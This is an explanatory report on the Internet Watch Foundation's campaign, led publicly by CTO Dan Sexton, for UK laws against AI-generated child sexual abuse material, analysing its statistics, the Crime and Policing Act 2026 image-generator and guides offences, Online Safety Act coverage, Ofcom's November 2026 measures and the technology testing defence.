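# Dan Sexton, the Internet Watch Foundation and the law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

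## What did Dan Sexton and the Internet Watch Foundation ask lawmakers to do, and why?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse online and works to remove them. This imagery is usually called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes realistic images made with artificial intelligence. Since 2023 the IWF has campaigned for new laws on AI-generated CSAM. Dan Sexton, its chief technology officer, has presented much of its case to journalists and Parliament.

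The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) dates from 1996. According to its *UK policy work*, it is one of the few organisations in the world with legal authority to search for illegal imagery instead of waiting for reports. Its analysts grade what they find, and technology companies use its lists of webpages and of hashes (digital fingerprints of known images) to block the material. Since 2020 it has also run the secretariat of the cross-party group of MPs and peers on children's online safety. The charity therefore counts the imagery, uses those figures in its campaigns and supports the parliamentarians who take up its cause. These overlapping roles are a good reason to examine how it arrives at its figures, but not to dismiss them.

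Sexton joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in February 2021 from the University of Cambridge, where he ran computing for the engineering department. According to his staff profile, the IWF's *Dan Sexton*, he leads IT, cybersecurity and software development and represents the charity to technology companies and police. He was still chief technology officer on 30 September 2026, when an IWF post reproduced in Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* called him "our CTO". In November the charity advertised for someone to lead both technology and product, a position that the IWF's *Chief Technology & Product Officer* describes as a new executive role. The advert does not mention Sexton, so it does not show whether he will stay.

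### UK law before 2025

The images themselves were already illegal. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers pseudo-photographs, meaning images made by computer or otherwise that appear to be photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats an AI-generated picture as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. Cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic sexual images of children come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which calls them prohibited images and makes it a crime to possess them.

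The gaps were in how the law covered the tools used to make the images. No specific offence covered an optimised model, which is an AI model that someone has further trained or altered to produce abuse imagery. A person could legally possess such a model even though generating a single image with it could be a crime.

The other gap was in the law on written guides. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", but the offence covered guidance on abusing real children, not instructions for making pseudo-photographs. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a briefing from the Youth Justice Legal Centre, adds that the previous government had promised to extend the offence to AI but that Parliament never passed the change.

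### Sexton's statements since 2023

On 18 July 2023 the IWF published the results of a five-week study in which it investigated 29 reports of suspected AI imagery and confirmed seven. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF ‘sounds alarm’* (2023), Sexton worried that analysts could spend time trying to identify and protect "children that do not exist" while real victims went unnoticed. Susie Hargreaves, then chief executive, asked the prime minister to treat the threat as the top priority at that year's global AI summit. She also said that the IWF was not yet seeing the images in huge numbers.

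By September he was talking about where the images came from. In a Guardian article reposted as SACPA's *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content* (2023), Sexton said the IWF believed that offenders were using open-source software on their own computers, which he called "a much harder problem to fix". A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can do that to a copy on a private machine. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, told peers the same week that developers cannot reverse the release of an open model. The government replied that its online safety bill would cover AI-generated CSAM and oblige social media platforms to keep it off their services. That addressed distribution but left the private creation of images, the problem Sexton had raised, largely unaddressed.

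Sexton was more hopeful in *Our CTO*, his essay for the IWF's annual report on 2023. He welcomed discussions in government and industry about "safety by design", the idea that developers should prevent abuse imagery before they release a model instead of leaving others to remove it afterwards. He also hoped that the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes online services assess and reduce illegal content, would lead every regulated platform to block known abuse images, including AI-generated ones.

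On 27 March 2025 Sexton gave evidence to the MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill and welcomed its proposed AI offences. His tone with parents the next year was bleaker. The Internet Watch Foundation's *UK parents warned over posting images of children* (2026) records a Guardian report of 3 July 2026 that the IWF and the National Crime Agency (NCA) were advising parents not to post photographs of their children publicly online. In a quotation collected in Bridgehead Communications' *chief technology officer at the IWF*, the charity's technology chief urges caution "because there is no protection". In September 2026 he spoke to Channel 4 about the latest figures and what governments and companies should do.

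### The demands

In public, Sexton mostly described the problem. The specific requests to lawmakers came largely from the IWF itself, in briefings and press releases, and fall into five categories.

1. Apply the Online Safety Act to AI imagery. Sexton's essay expressed this as a hope. The Internet Watch Foundation's *King’s Speech Debate 15 November 2023* (2023), a briefing for parliamentarians, asked them to keep scrutinising the Act and to see that Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, used all its powers. In Hardy (2025), in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, the IWF's communications director described a meeting of experts that she had chaired on whether the Act could deal with chatbots.

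2. Criminalise optimised models and guides. The November 2023 briefing asked for a ban on manuals, through an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill then before Parliament. The IWF's 2024 manifesto, the Internet Watch Foundation's *One Step Ahead*, called for a ban on models trained or fine-tuned on illegal images of children as well.

3. Require safety by design. In 2023 the IWF complained that no regulator oversaw AI technologies and data sets before their release. By March 2026 it wanted a legal duty on companies to evaluate and safeguard models first, as set out in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, backed "binding legislation on AI" that October.

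4. Close the gaps in EU law. AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The charity supports the recast directive, a proposed law that would update the criminal offences every member state must have.

5. Cooperate across borders. Hargreaves called for international collaboration in October 2023, in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*. In February 2025 the charity urged other governments to copy the UK's planned offences, so that offenders would have nowhere to hide.

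The IWF's smaller requests included a ban on "nudifying" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and an offence covering tools that simulate sexual communication with a child. It also asked for a wider remit so that it could inspect the data sets that developers use to train AI.

The second demand, a ban on models and guides, lets police bring charges before they find any images, but it targets people who already intend to break the law. The third, safety by design, applies to developers, most of whom have no such intent. It is the only one of the five demands that directly affects an open model before its release, after which it can't be recalled. It is also the most contentious. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Guardian in 2023 that open-source AI keeps the technology out of the hands of a few very large companies, even though some people will misuse it.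 The IWF can point to a Savanta poll of 2,204 UK adults in March 2026, in which 82% wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design. The poll is decent evidence that the principle is popular, but little evidence of what people would give up for it.

Some of the IWF's allies doubted how much criminal law could do by itself. When the government announced the new offences, Deborah Denis of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, welcomed them but said "we cannot arrest our way out of this problem" (Internet Watch Foundation, *New AI child sexual abuse laws announced following IWF campaign*, 2025).

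### What the IWF's figures count

Nearly every announcement on this subject cites the IWF's statistics, which are easy to misread because some count "reports" and others count individual images and videos. A report is one webpage, which may contain one illegal image or many, as the notes to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explain.

| Period | What the IWF counted | Number | Source |
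|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Confirmed reports | 51 | Internet Watch Foundation |
| 2024 | Confirmed reports | 245, of which 193 realistic | Internet Watch Foundation |
| January–October 2024 | Reports acted on | 199 | UK government |
| January–October 2025 | Reports acted on | 426 | UK government |
| 2025 | Reports with realistic imagery | 491 | Internet Watch Foundation |
| 2025 | Realistic images and videos | 8,029, of which 3,443 videos | Internet Watch Foundation |
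| January–June 2026 | Still images only | 6,310 | Pandey |

The two figures for 2024 differ mainly because 245 covers the whole year and 199 covers only January to October. Only 193 of the full year's reports involved realistic imagery, so the 199 must include some that did not. The 491 reports for 2025 count only realistic imagery, so the comparable 2024 figure is 193. Comparing 491 with all 245 confirmed reports would understate the rise.

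The number of reports and the number of images can move in opposite directions. Between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, reports more than doubled, while the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The government's headline gave the rise in reports, and its notes mentioned the fall in images and videos. The two counts also differed greatly in 2023, when the IWF confirmed 51 reports in the entire year but a study of one month's posts on a single forum found 2,978 illegal images.

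The trend also depends on the end date. The IWF reported a drop of about 14% in images and videos up to October 2025, but a 14% increase for the whole year. If both counts used the same categories, roughly 2,500 of the year's 8,029 items came from November and December.

AI-generated still images fell by around a third in 2025, to 4,586, so videos account for that year's entire increase in AI-generated material. The IWF counted 15,036 AI-generated items over 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, and only 13 of those were videos. The 6,310 stills from the first half of 2026 exceed the total for all of 2025 but not the roughly 7,000 for 2024. At the same pace, 2026 will easily pass 2024. Pandey gives the 2025 total for stills as 4,512, but the IWF's annual data page gives 4,586. With the higher number, the increase from all of 2025 to the first half of 2026 is 38% instead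 of the reported 40%.

None of these figures measures how much AI-generated abuse imagery exists. The IWF says its video count depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In one six-month period in 2024, members of the public supplied 78% of the reports it confirmed as AI-generated, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *More people exposed to AI child sexual abuse images and videos* (2024). The count excludes images that people make and keep offline. Analysts also have to recognise an image as synthetic before they can record it as such, and this is probably getting harder. The IWF says the polished look that used to identify many AI images was no longer a reliable sign in 2025, so some may now be recorded as non-AI images. Those it did recognise made up about 1% of the 449,298 criminal images it recorded that year.

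The numbers show only that one hotline is finding a much larger amount of realistic AI material than it did in 2023, and that the number of videos it found rose from almost none to thousands in a year. They aren't enough to estimate how much material exists in total or how fast that total is growing.

### Does synthetic imagery harm real children?

The IWF's case for new laws rests on the answer being yes, and it gives several reasons. They are not equally well supported.

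The strongest reason concerns children whose faces or bodies appear in the images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025) reports that Sexton told MPs analysts had found dozens of AI models trained on real victims of sexual abuse. Analysts also report new images of victims they already know from older material. Their job is to recognise these children, and their direct observations refute the idea that the imagery has no victims. The IWF does not say what share of the images involves an identifiable child.

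Children with no history of abuse can also become targets. The National Crime Agency describes a gang that took pupils' pictures from a UK school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them and tried to blackmail the school. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but reports from children suggest it is not isolated. Under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 they made 420 reports of images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, though not all of those fakes involved AI.

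Sexton's argument was a prediction that synthetic victims would draw attention away from real ones. Chris Farrimond of the NCA agreed at the time that a larger volume of material could slow the identification of children in need of protection. This is plausible, since an investigator who cannot tell whether a child is real has to assume that the child is. But neither man gave a figure for the time lost or cited a case in which police missed a real child for this reason.

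The claim with the weakest support is that the imagery leads people to abuse children in person. Hargreaves said in 2023 that "we know there is a link" between viewing abuse imagery and committing contact offences, and the charity repeated this to parliamentarians that November. Hardy wrote in 2025 that research shows viewing CSAM, AI-generated or not, can escalate offending. They named no study in these statements. The NCA says much the same from its experience of policing, which gives the claim some support. But a link does not show that viewing the images causes abuse, because people already inclined to abuse children may be more likely to seek them out, and a finding about photographs of real abuse might not apply to synthetic pictures. The claim could well be true, but the demands do not depend on it, since the harm to children whose likenesses offenders use is reason enough to act against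 the models that produce the images.

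## Has the UK made it a crime to make or hold AI models built to produce abuse imagery?

Parliament has created the offence, but it may not be in force yet. Once it is, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The legal term means anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or to facilitate their creation, and it covers the optimised models that the IWF wanted to ban. In late August 2026, the official text still listed the offence as not yet in force. It is unclear from later official notices whether that has changed.

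### From the announcement to the Act

Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced the offence on 1 February 2025, together with a wider ban on guides and a new crime of running abuse sites. Britain would be the first country with AI offences of this kind, according to *Britain to Outlaw Using AI Tools to 'Nudeify' Children's Images*, a GigaLaw news digest. The headline was misleading, because tools that "nudeify" pictures were only part of the government's plan.

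The government put the offences into the Crime and Policing Bill, and on 27 March 2025 Sexton gave evidence to the committee of MPs examining it. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he told them that people could share the models and the guides freely and that the law's ambiguity encouraged offending. He also described one find of 128 models, each trained on a specific victim.

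The government later used the same find to justify the offence. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May 2026, described an anonymous webpage with links to models featuring the likeness of 128 named victims. Sexton counted models rather than victims, but the two accounts agree if each model depicted one child. The webpage shows that offenders were building models around individual, identifiable children, though one webpage can't show how common such models are.

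Sexton's claim about ambiguity is harder to check because it depends on what offenders believed about the law. But the law did have a gap, and offenders were selling the models to one another at a significant profit, according to the factsheet. Until the new offence starts, a seller who has no illegal images may not have committed an obvious crime.

The Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

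### What the offence covers

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales by inserting section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Act defines a "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can apply to a file on a laptop or to a website that generates images on request. The definition does not mention AI, and its use of the word "facilitating" probably extends it to components that work only with other software.

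Prosecutors do not have to find any images, but they must show that someone made or adapted the model "for use for" creating them, so the test is purpose rather than capability. Many ordinary image models could produce something illegal if a user tried hard enough, but their developers did not make them for that. A model trained specifically to produce abuse images counts as a generator even if it works badly. Models with several purposes are harder to judge, and the Act does not say how much of the purpose has to be criminal.

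The definition covers indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, together with prohibited images such as drawings (with an exception for material from classified films). For Scotland, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* limits it to photographs and pseudo-photographs. Someone who adapted a model to produce only sexual cartoons of children would therefore commit the offence in England but not in Scotland. The factsheet wrongly gives the wider definition for the whole UK.

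The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for making an indecent photograph of a child under the Protection of Children Act 1978. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months in England, Wales or Scotland, or at least six months in Northern Ireland, also go on the sex offenders register. The new offence will probably matter most when police find a model but no images, or when a trader supplies models without making images.

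Companies can commit the offence too. A director, manager or similar officer is also guilty if the company committed it with their "consent or connivance", but not if they were merely careless.

### The defences, and who has to prove them

| Defence or exemption | Conduct it applies to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested material | Possession | Nobody asked for the generator on the defendant's behalf, and the defendant did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
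| Lack of knowledge | Possession, supply and offers to supply | The defendant did not know that it was a generator and had no cause to suspect it |
| Work against crime | All of the conduct | The defendant acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world |
| Intelligence agencies | All of the conduct | A member of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ acted for the purposes of the agency's functions |
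| Ofcom | All of the conduct | Someone working for or assisting the regulator acted for the purposes of its online safety functions |
| Internet hosting | Storing users' material | The provider did not know about the generator when the user uploaded it, and promptly removed it or blocked access on finding out |

Defendants have to prove all of these defences except the last, the hosting rule. In English criminal law that normally means showing that the defence is more likely than not true, a lower standard than the one prosecutors must meet. Parliament worded the hosting rule differently, so that a provider that meets its conditions "does not commit an offence". Similar exemptions cover companies that only carry internet traffic or store temporary copies of it.

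People who make or adapt a generator cannot use the defence based on lack of knowledge. This makes sense if the purpose test works as Parliament seems to have intended, because it is hard to build something for a purpose without knowing that purpose.

### Four people and one model

Someone who adapts a general-purpose image model to produce abuse images of children commits the offence by adapting it, before generating any images. They commit it again by keeping the adapted model. If they then make an image, prosecutors can also charge them under the 1978 Act.

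Suppose a man sends a woman a model built to produce child sexual abuse imagery, and she passes it on to someone else. She has supplied it, whether or not anyone paid her. If she says she thought it was an ordinary model, she has to prove both that she did not know what it was and that she had no cause to suspect. The file's name, its description or where she got it could be enough to defeat this defence. Not having asked for the model would help her only against a charge of possession.

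Somebody then uploads the model to a hosting company that stores millions of files. The company is protected as long as it doesn't know about the model and the uploader isn't acting under its authority or control. Once it knows, it has to remove the file or block access "promptly", with no fixed number of hours. This is more generous than the woman's defence, which she loses if she had cause to suspect, whereas the hosting exemption depends on what the company actually knew. Nothing in section 46A makes the company search its servers, so a notice from the IWF or the police could end its protection.

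The fourth person developed the original model and released it publicly. On an ordinary reading, the developer has committed no offence under section 46A, because the original was not made for creating abuse images. The adapted copy is the generator. Knowing that some users will misuse a general-purpose model does not change what the developer made it for. The government takes the same position in its factsheet, where it answers a question about whether it would punish developers for what offenders do by stating that "This offence will not criminalise AI developers."

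That reply is broader than the law. No provision exempts developers as a group, and a developer who built a model to produce abuse imagery would be guilty like anyone else. The purpose test protects other developers. It also means that the offence does not require developers to test a model or add safeguards before release, which is what the IWF meant by safety by design.

### Guides and abuse sites

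Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the "paedophile manual" offence to advice or guidance about "creating CSA images", including prohibited images. The offence had not covered guides to producing AI imagery, which the IWF had found in circulation as early as March 2023. The maximum sentence remains three years.

Scotland had no manuals offence, so section 76 creates one. The Scottish version again leaves out prohibited images, but it expressly covers guidance on committing the image-generator offence, while the English definition refers to making the images themselves. A guide that dealt only with building a model would fit the Scottish wording more easily, although an English prosecutor could argue that building the model is part of creating the images.

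Section 77 targets people who run abuse sites. It makes it a crime to provide, maintain, moderate or control access to an internet service, or to help people share content on it, with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove the intention, so a service provider is not guilty if its users commit abuse offences without its knowledge.

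### Are the offences in force?

None of these offences came into force at Royal Assent. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Home Office bring sections 72, 75 and 77 into force by regulations. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decides when its own image-generator offence begins, and Scottish ministers decide when the Scottish model and guides offences begin. The same conduct could therefore become criminal on different dates in different parts of the UK.

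Only some of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*, an undated course description for lawyers, lists many of the offences as still needing regulations. The official text from late August marked sections 72 to 80 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

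By mid-October the government had made four sets of commencement regulations. The official contents page for the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, updated to 6 November, lists one change still to be added to the text, the start of section 242, which does not deal with abuse imagery. Section 72 or 75 could still have started earlier, because editors remove a change from the list once they have added it. Powell's *MOJ circular* reported on 9 November that a Ministry of Justice circular had announced that sections 104, 105, 107 and 137, which cover child abduction and certain kinds of pornography, were in force.

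The last clear evidence is from late August, when neither section 72 nor section 75 had started. The November circular doesn't mention them, but this is weak evidence that they still hadn't started, since the circular came from a different department and concerned other offences. No prosecutions under section 46A are publicly known. When the offence begins, it will not apply to earlier conduct, so nobody can be charged with having made a model before that date. Anyone who still has the model afterwards can be charged with possessing it.

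The Home Office's police guidance from October 2026, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), covers a different offence, so it does not show that the ban on CSA image-generators is already in use. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds this other offence to the 2003 Act as section 66I. It targets the "nudifying" tools that the IWF also wanted to ban. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* summary lists making, adapting, supplying and offering such tools, but not possessing them, whereas possessing a CSA image-generator is itself a crime under section 46A.

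### Objections to the offences

The uncertain scope of the purpose test worries people who work with open models, and the concern is reasonable. A programmer might remove the safety filters from an image model and publish the result for adults who want legal pornography, knowing that some users will produce abuse images with it. This is probably not an offence under the wording of section 46A, since the programmer did not adapt the model for that use. But prosecutors could cite the way the programmer advertised it or answered users' questions as evidence of another purpose. Until a court decides such a case, cautious developers will have to guess where the limit is.

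The law on guides excuses anyone who can prove a "legitimate reason" for having one. Section 46A has no such general excuse, so a safety team that adapts a model to find out how offenders could misuse it would have to rely on the defence for preventing or investigating crime. That defence is fairly wide and would probably cover the IWF's analysts, but it is less certain to cover an academic studying how models behave. The Act's separate technology testing defence could fill some of this gap for organisations that ministers authorise to test models.

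The burden of proof is a more serious objection. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must prove that a person who makes or supplies a hacking tool intended or expected criminal use. Under section 46A, once prosecutors have proved that a file is a generator and that the defendant had it, the defendant must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This is close to how the law already treats indecent photographs of children. But opening a model file, unlike opening a photograph, doesn't show what it is, so people who download models in bulk could have a generator without realising. That ought to help them in court, because a file that looks like any other gives little cause for suspicion. Judges could also interpret "prove" as requiring the defendant only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove, as they sometimes have with other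 statutes.

Section 46A also applies to children, from the age of ten in England and Wales, because it sets no age limit of its own. A 14-year-old who downloads a generator to make pictures of a classmate commits the same offence as an adult who sells them. The Act also makes this offence an exception to the Modern Slavery Act 2015 defence for trafficking victims, including children, whose exploiters made them commit crimes. A child pressured by a gang into storing models would need to prove one of the other defences or rely on duress, which is much harder to establish.

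Parliament allowed only offenders who were 18 or over to be put on the sex offenders register for the Scottish guides offence, but it set no such condition for image-generators. Prosecutors have to consider whether charging a child is in the public interest, and few children would receive a sentence long enough to put them on the register. A child's protection therefore depends mostly on the judgement of prosecutors and courts, and very little on the Act.

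Offenders abroad are the hardest to prosecute. UK nationals and companies can commit the offence anywhere in the world, even where local law allows what they did. For foreign nationals who live in the UK, and for people who later move there or become British, conduct abroad counts only if it was also a crime where it happened. Few countries had an equivalent law when Britain announced its own. The offence largely doesn't cover a foreigner who builds a model overseas and has no connection with the UK. Sending the model to someone in Britain might count as supplying it there, but the police would still have to get hold of the sender. The recipient will be much easier to prosecute, for possessing the model in the UK.

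## How far does UK online safety law cover AI-generated imagery and the systems that make it?

The Online Safety Act applies to AI-generated abuse images when people share them on a platform or find them through a search engine, but it does not cover many of the systems that make them. Since April 2026 ministers have had the power to extend the Act to AI services, and they must normally report to Parliament on their progress by the end of December.

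### Images on platforms

The Act became law in October 2023 and should be fully in operation by mid-2027, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026). The Act places duties on services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. Social networks and search engines have to assess the risk of illegal content and run systems to reduce it.

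Those duties do not depend on how someone made the content. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that AI-generated material shared by users comes under the same rules as their other posts. A realistic AI image of child abuse is already illegal as a pseudo-photograph, so a social network has the same duty to deal with it as with a camera image. The Act was therefore already wide enough for the blocking Sexton had hoped for in his 2023 essay, but Ofcom still had to decide which platforms should use which tools.

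### Generators and chatbots that stand alone

The Act covers a chatbot only if it is a regulated service or part of one. This includes chatbots built into social networks and those that search several websites. The Act may not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and answers from its own model.

Image generators have the same gap. If a website shows each generated picture only to the person who requested it, users share nothing with each other, so the site has no duty under the Act to assess whether people are using it to make abuse images. If the owner adds a public gallery of users' pictures, the site probably becomes a regulated service, although the generator has not changed. The criminal law on making abuse images applies in both cases.

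The IWF's 2025 meeting of experts on chatbots was about this gap. Even if the gap were closed, online safety law would not cover the open-source software on private computers that Sexton warned about in 2023.

### The 2026 Act created a power, not a duty

In early 2026 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it require chatbots outside the Online Safety Act to protect users from illegal content. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate legislation he already considered too prescriptive.

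Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, thought the amendment was too weak. In the Lords debate of 18 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she objected that it left everything to the minister's discretion, did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content. The same day the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. RPC expected the government to resist this in the Commons because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

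Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force at Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. Under section 216A, the Secretary of State "may by regulations" amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes a power to widen the Online Safety Act, which matches the text. The law firm Wiggin lists a chatbot offence among the changes, but Part 17, which contains the power, has no such offence. Wiggin's description fits the version that the Lords voted for in March.

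The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of what the service does, so it includes image generators as well as chatbots. Regulations could give these services the duties that social networks already have, including assessing risks and reporting child abuse material. The regulations could also let Ofcom demand information and impose fines, and could apply to overseas companies with links to the UK. Ministers could exempt some kinds of service.

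Kidron's complaint about discretion still holds, because section 216A does not oblige ministers to make regulations. Her complaint about definitions is weaker against the final text, which defines an "AI service" broadly and does not need to define a chatbot. The restriction to illegal content matters for other harms to children but makes little difference to abuse imagery, which is already illegal.

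Under section 249, ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already laid draft regulations. Parliament would then have to approve any regulations. No duties under section 216A were publicly known in early December, so stand-alone generators apparently remained outside the regime.

### Hash matching and new images

Hash matching is the main tool against known abuse images on platforms that the Act already covers. After an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software adds its hash, a digital fingerprint, to a list. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform calculates its hash and compares it with the list. Ofcom explains in its advice on intimate images that the technique can catch similar versions of a picture as well as exact copies. So resizing or lightly editing an image will not necessarily hide it.

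The hash describes how a particular picture looks, so a newly generated image usually won't match any on the list, even if it shows a child whom analysts recognise from older material. Once someone finds the image and adds its hash, platforms can block further copies. But a generator can produce new images faster than analysts can review them, so a list of known images will always be incomplete.

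Detecting material that nobody has reported usually requires a classifier, which is software trained to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Classifiers make mistakes. For example, if a platform checked 100 million innocent pictures a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would have 10,000 false alarms every day. Hash matching makes far fewer errors of this kind because it looks for pictures that a person has already judged to show abuse.

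### Ofcom's decisions of 16 November 2026

*Online Safety* (Ofcom, 2026), a statement published on 16 November, extended Ofcom's existing recommendation on hash matching to more services and added measures on unseen material and offending users. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) gives further details of which services and users the measures affect.

| Measure | Where it applies | Effect on AI-generated imagery |
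|---|---|---|
| Wider hash matching | More services than before, including pornography sites where users share content | Catches copies of AI images already on a list |
| Detection of unseen abuse images | Large platforms, for content that users share publicly | Can catch a new AI image when someone posts it |
| Permanent bans | Adults on any platform that hosts users' content, with some exceptions | Removes users who generate, upload or share abuse material |

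These are Ofcom's final decisions, following consultations in April and June 2025, but they still have to go through Parliament. Martin reports that they would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, though Ofcom gave no start date in its statement. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) calls them "proposed", which is misleading about Ofcom's decision but fair in that platforms do not have to act on them yet.

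Official announcements made the rules sound more immediate than they were. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the culture department, DCMS, referred to "new laws". Ofcom headlined its statement *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), but in it Ofcom was "recommending" measures for its codes of practice. A company that follows a code counts as meeting the duties it covers. Not following a recommendation isn't an offence in itself, but the company must then meet those duties another way, and breaching them can lead to a fine of up to 10% of its global revenue.

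The most important change for AI imagery is the detection of unseen material, which doesn't require an analyst to have found the picture first. The limit to public posts on large platforms excludes private messages and smaller sites. Campaigners had also asked for technology on people's own devices to check images for abuse, but Ofcom replied that it had no power under the Act to regulate devices. All three measures therefore fail to cover an offender who makes images at home and keeps them there.

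Ofcom's approach to encrypted chats is more contentious. Platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms, and Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The bans have exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report images they were sent. Those exceptions are necessary because a harasser could otherwise get someone banned by sending them an illegal picture. But they leave open what happens when a classifier is wrong, and a permanent ban would be a severe penalty for such an error.

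The IWF says in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that its evidence shaped the new rules. It had asked for wider use of hash matching, so the rules are a success for its campaign. The charity also has an organisational interest in hash matching, because it supplies hash lists to technology companies that pay to be members. That interest doesn't weaken the case for blocking images that analysts have already confirmed as illegal.

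### Why developers could not safely test their models

All of these measures apply after someone has made an image. To prevent a model from producing one, a developer needs to test its safeguards, and the obvious way is to try to get past them. A successful attempt creates an image that is illegal to make under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The Act has an exception for work against crime, but a company checking a product before launch could not be sure of qualifying.

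As a result, according to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The memorandum also explains that the original Bill contained a power to authorise testing, but only for investigating child sexual abuse image-generators.

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a broader power that would also cover other child sexual abuse content, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images shared or created without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). This matters for chatbots, which can produce illegal text without making a picture. Later that month, the minister told peers that testers risked prosecution if they created illegal images, and that a defence would help companies find weaknesses and "design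 out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

### How the technology testing defence would work

The final version, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only allows ministers to create the defence. Several steps have to follow before a tester can rely on that defence.

1. The Secretary of State makes regulations setting out the defence, after consulting the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland on any parts that fall within their powers.
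2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations to carry out tests. The Act does not limit who they can be. When the government announced the amendment, it mentioned AI developers and child protection organisations such as the IWF.
3. The testers work under conditions, which the regulations can set or leave to the minister. The regulations can also provide for fees, for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, and for fines when a tester breaks the conditions.
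4. An authorised tester who faces a charge for something done during a test can then use the defence.

The tests can serve two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone built or adapted a system to produce illegal material, which would suit a model that police or analysts had found online. The other is to check whether an ordinary system can produce such material, which a developer would want to know before release. The possible defences cover making and possessing abuse images, possessing guides, and the image-generator offence in section 72. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of an organisation that needs to possess a generator to find out what it can do.

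The Act does not specify how testers should store or destroy illegal images, how many they may create, or who should check the results. The scheme's safety depends on these details, which ministers can settle only in the regulations or in each authorisation. It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations since the power came into force, and no authorised testers are publicly known. Until ministers have made regulations and authorised testers, a developer that creates an illegal image during a test has no protection from section 111.

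RPC suggested that AI companies "vigorously stress test" the safeguards that prevent illegal use of their chatbots. That is sensible advice for most risks, but for abuse imagery a thorough test could itself involve a crime. Developers can still screen their training data against lists of known abuse images without generating anything, but this can't establish what the model is able to produce.

### Should testing be compulsory?

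The government's scheme would permit testing without requiring it. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the amendment in November 2025 but argued that developers should have a legal duty to use the new provision. The government's own reasoning helps the charity's case, since Hanson called continuous testing "critical" in his letter and it is hard to see why something critical should be left to each company. Careful developers will probably ask for authorisation, but those whose models most need testing have the least reason to do so.

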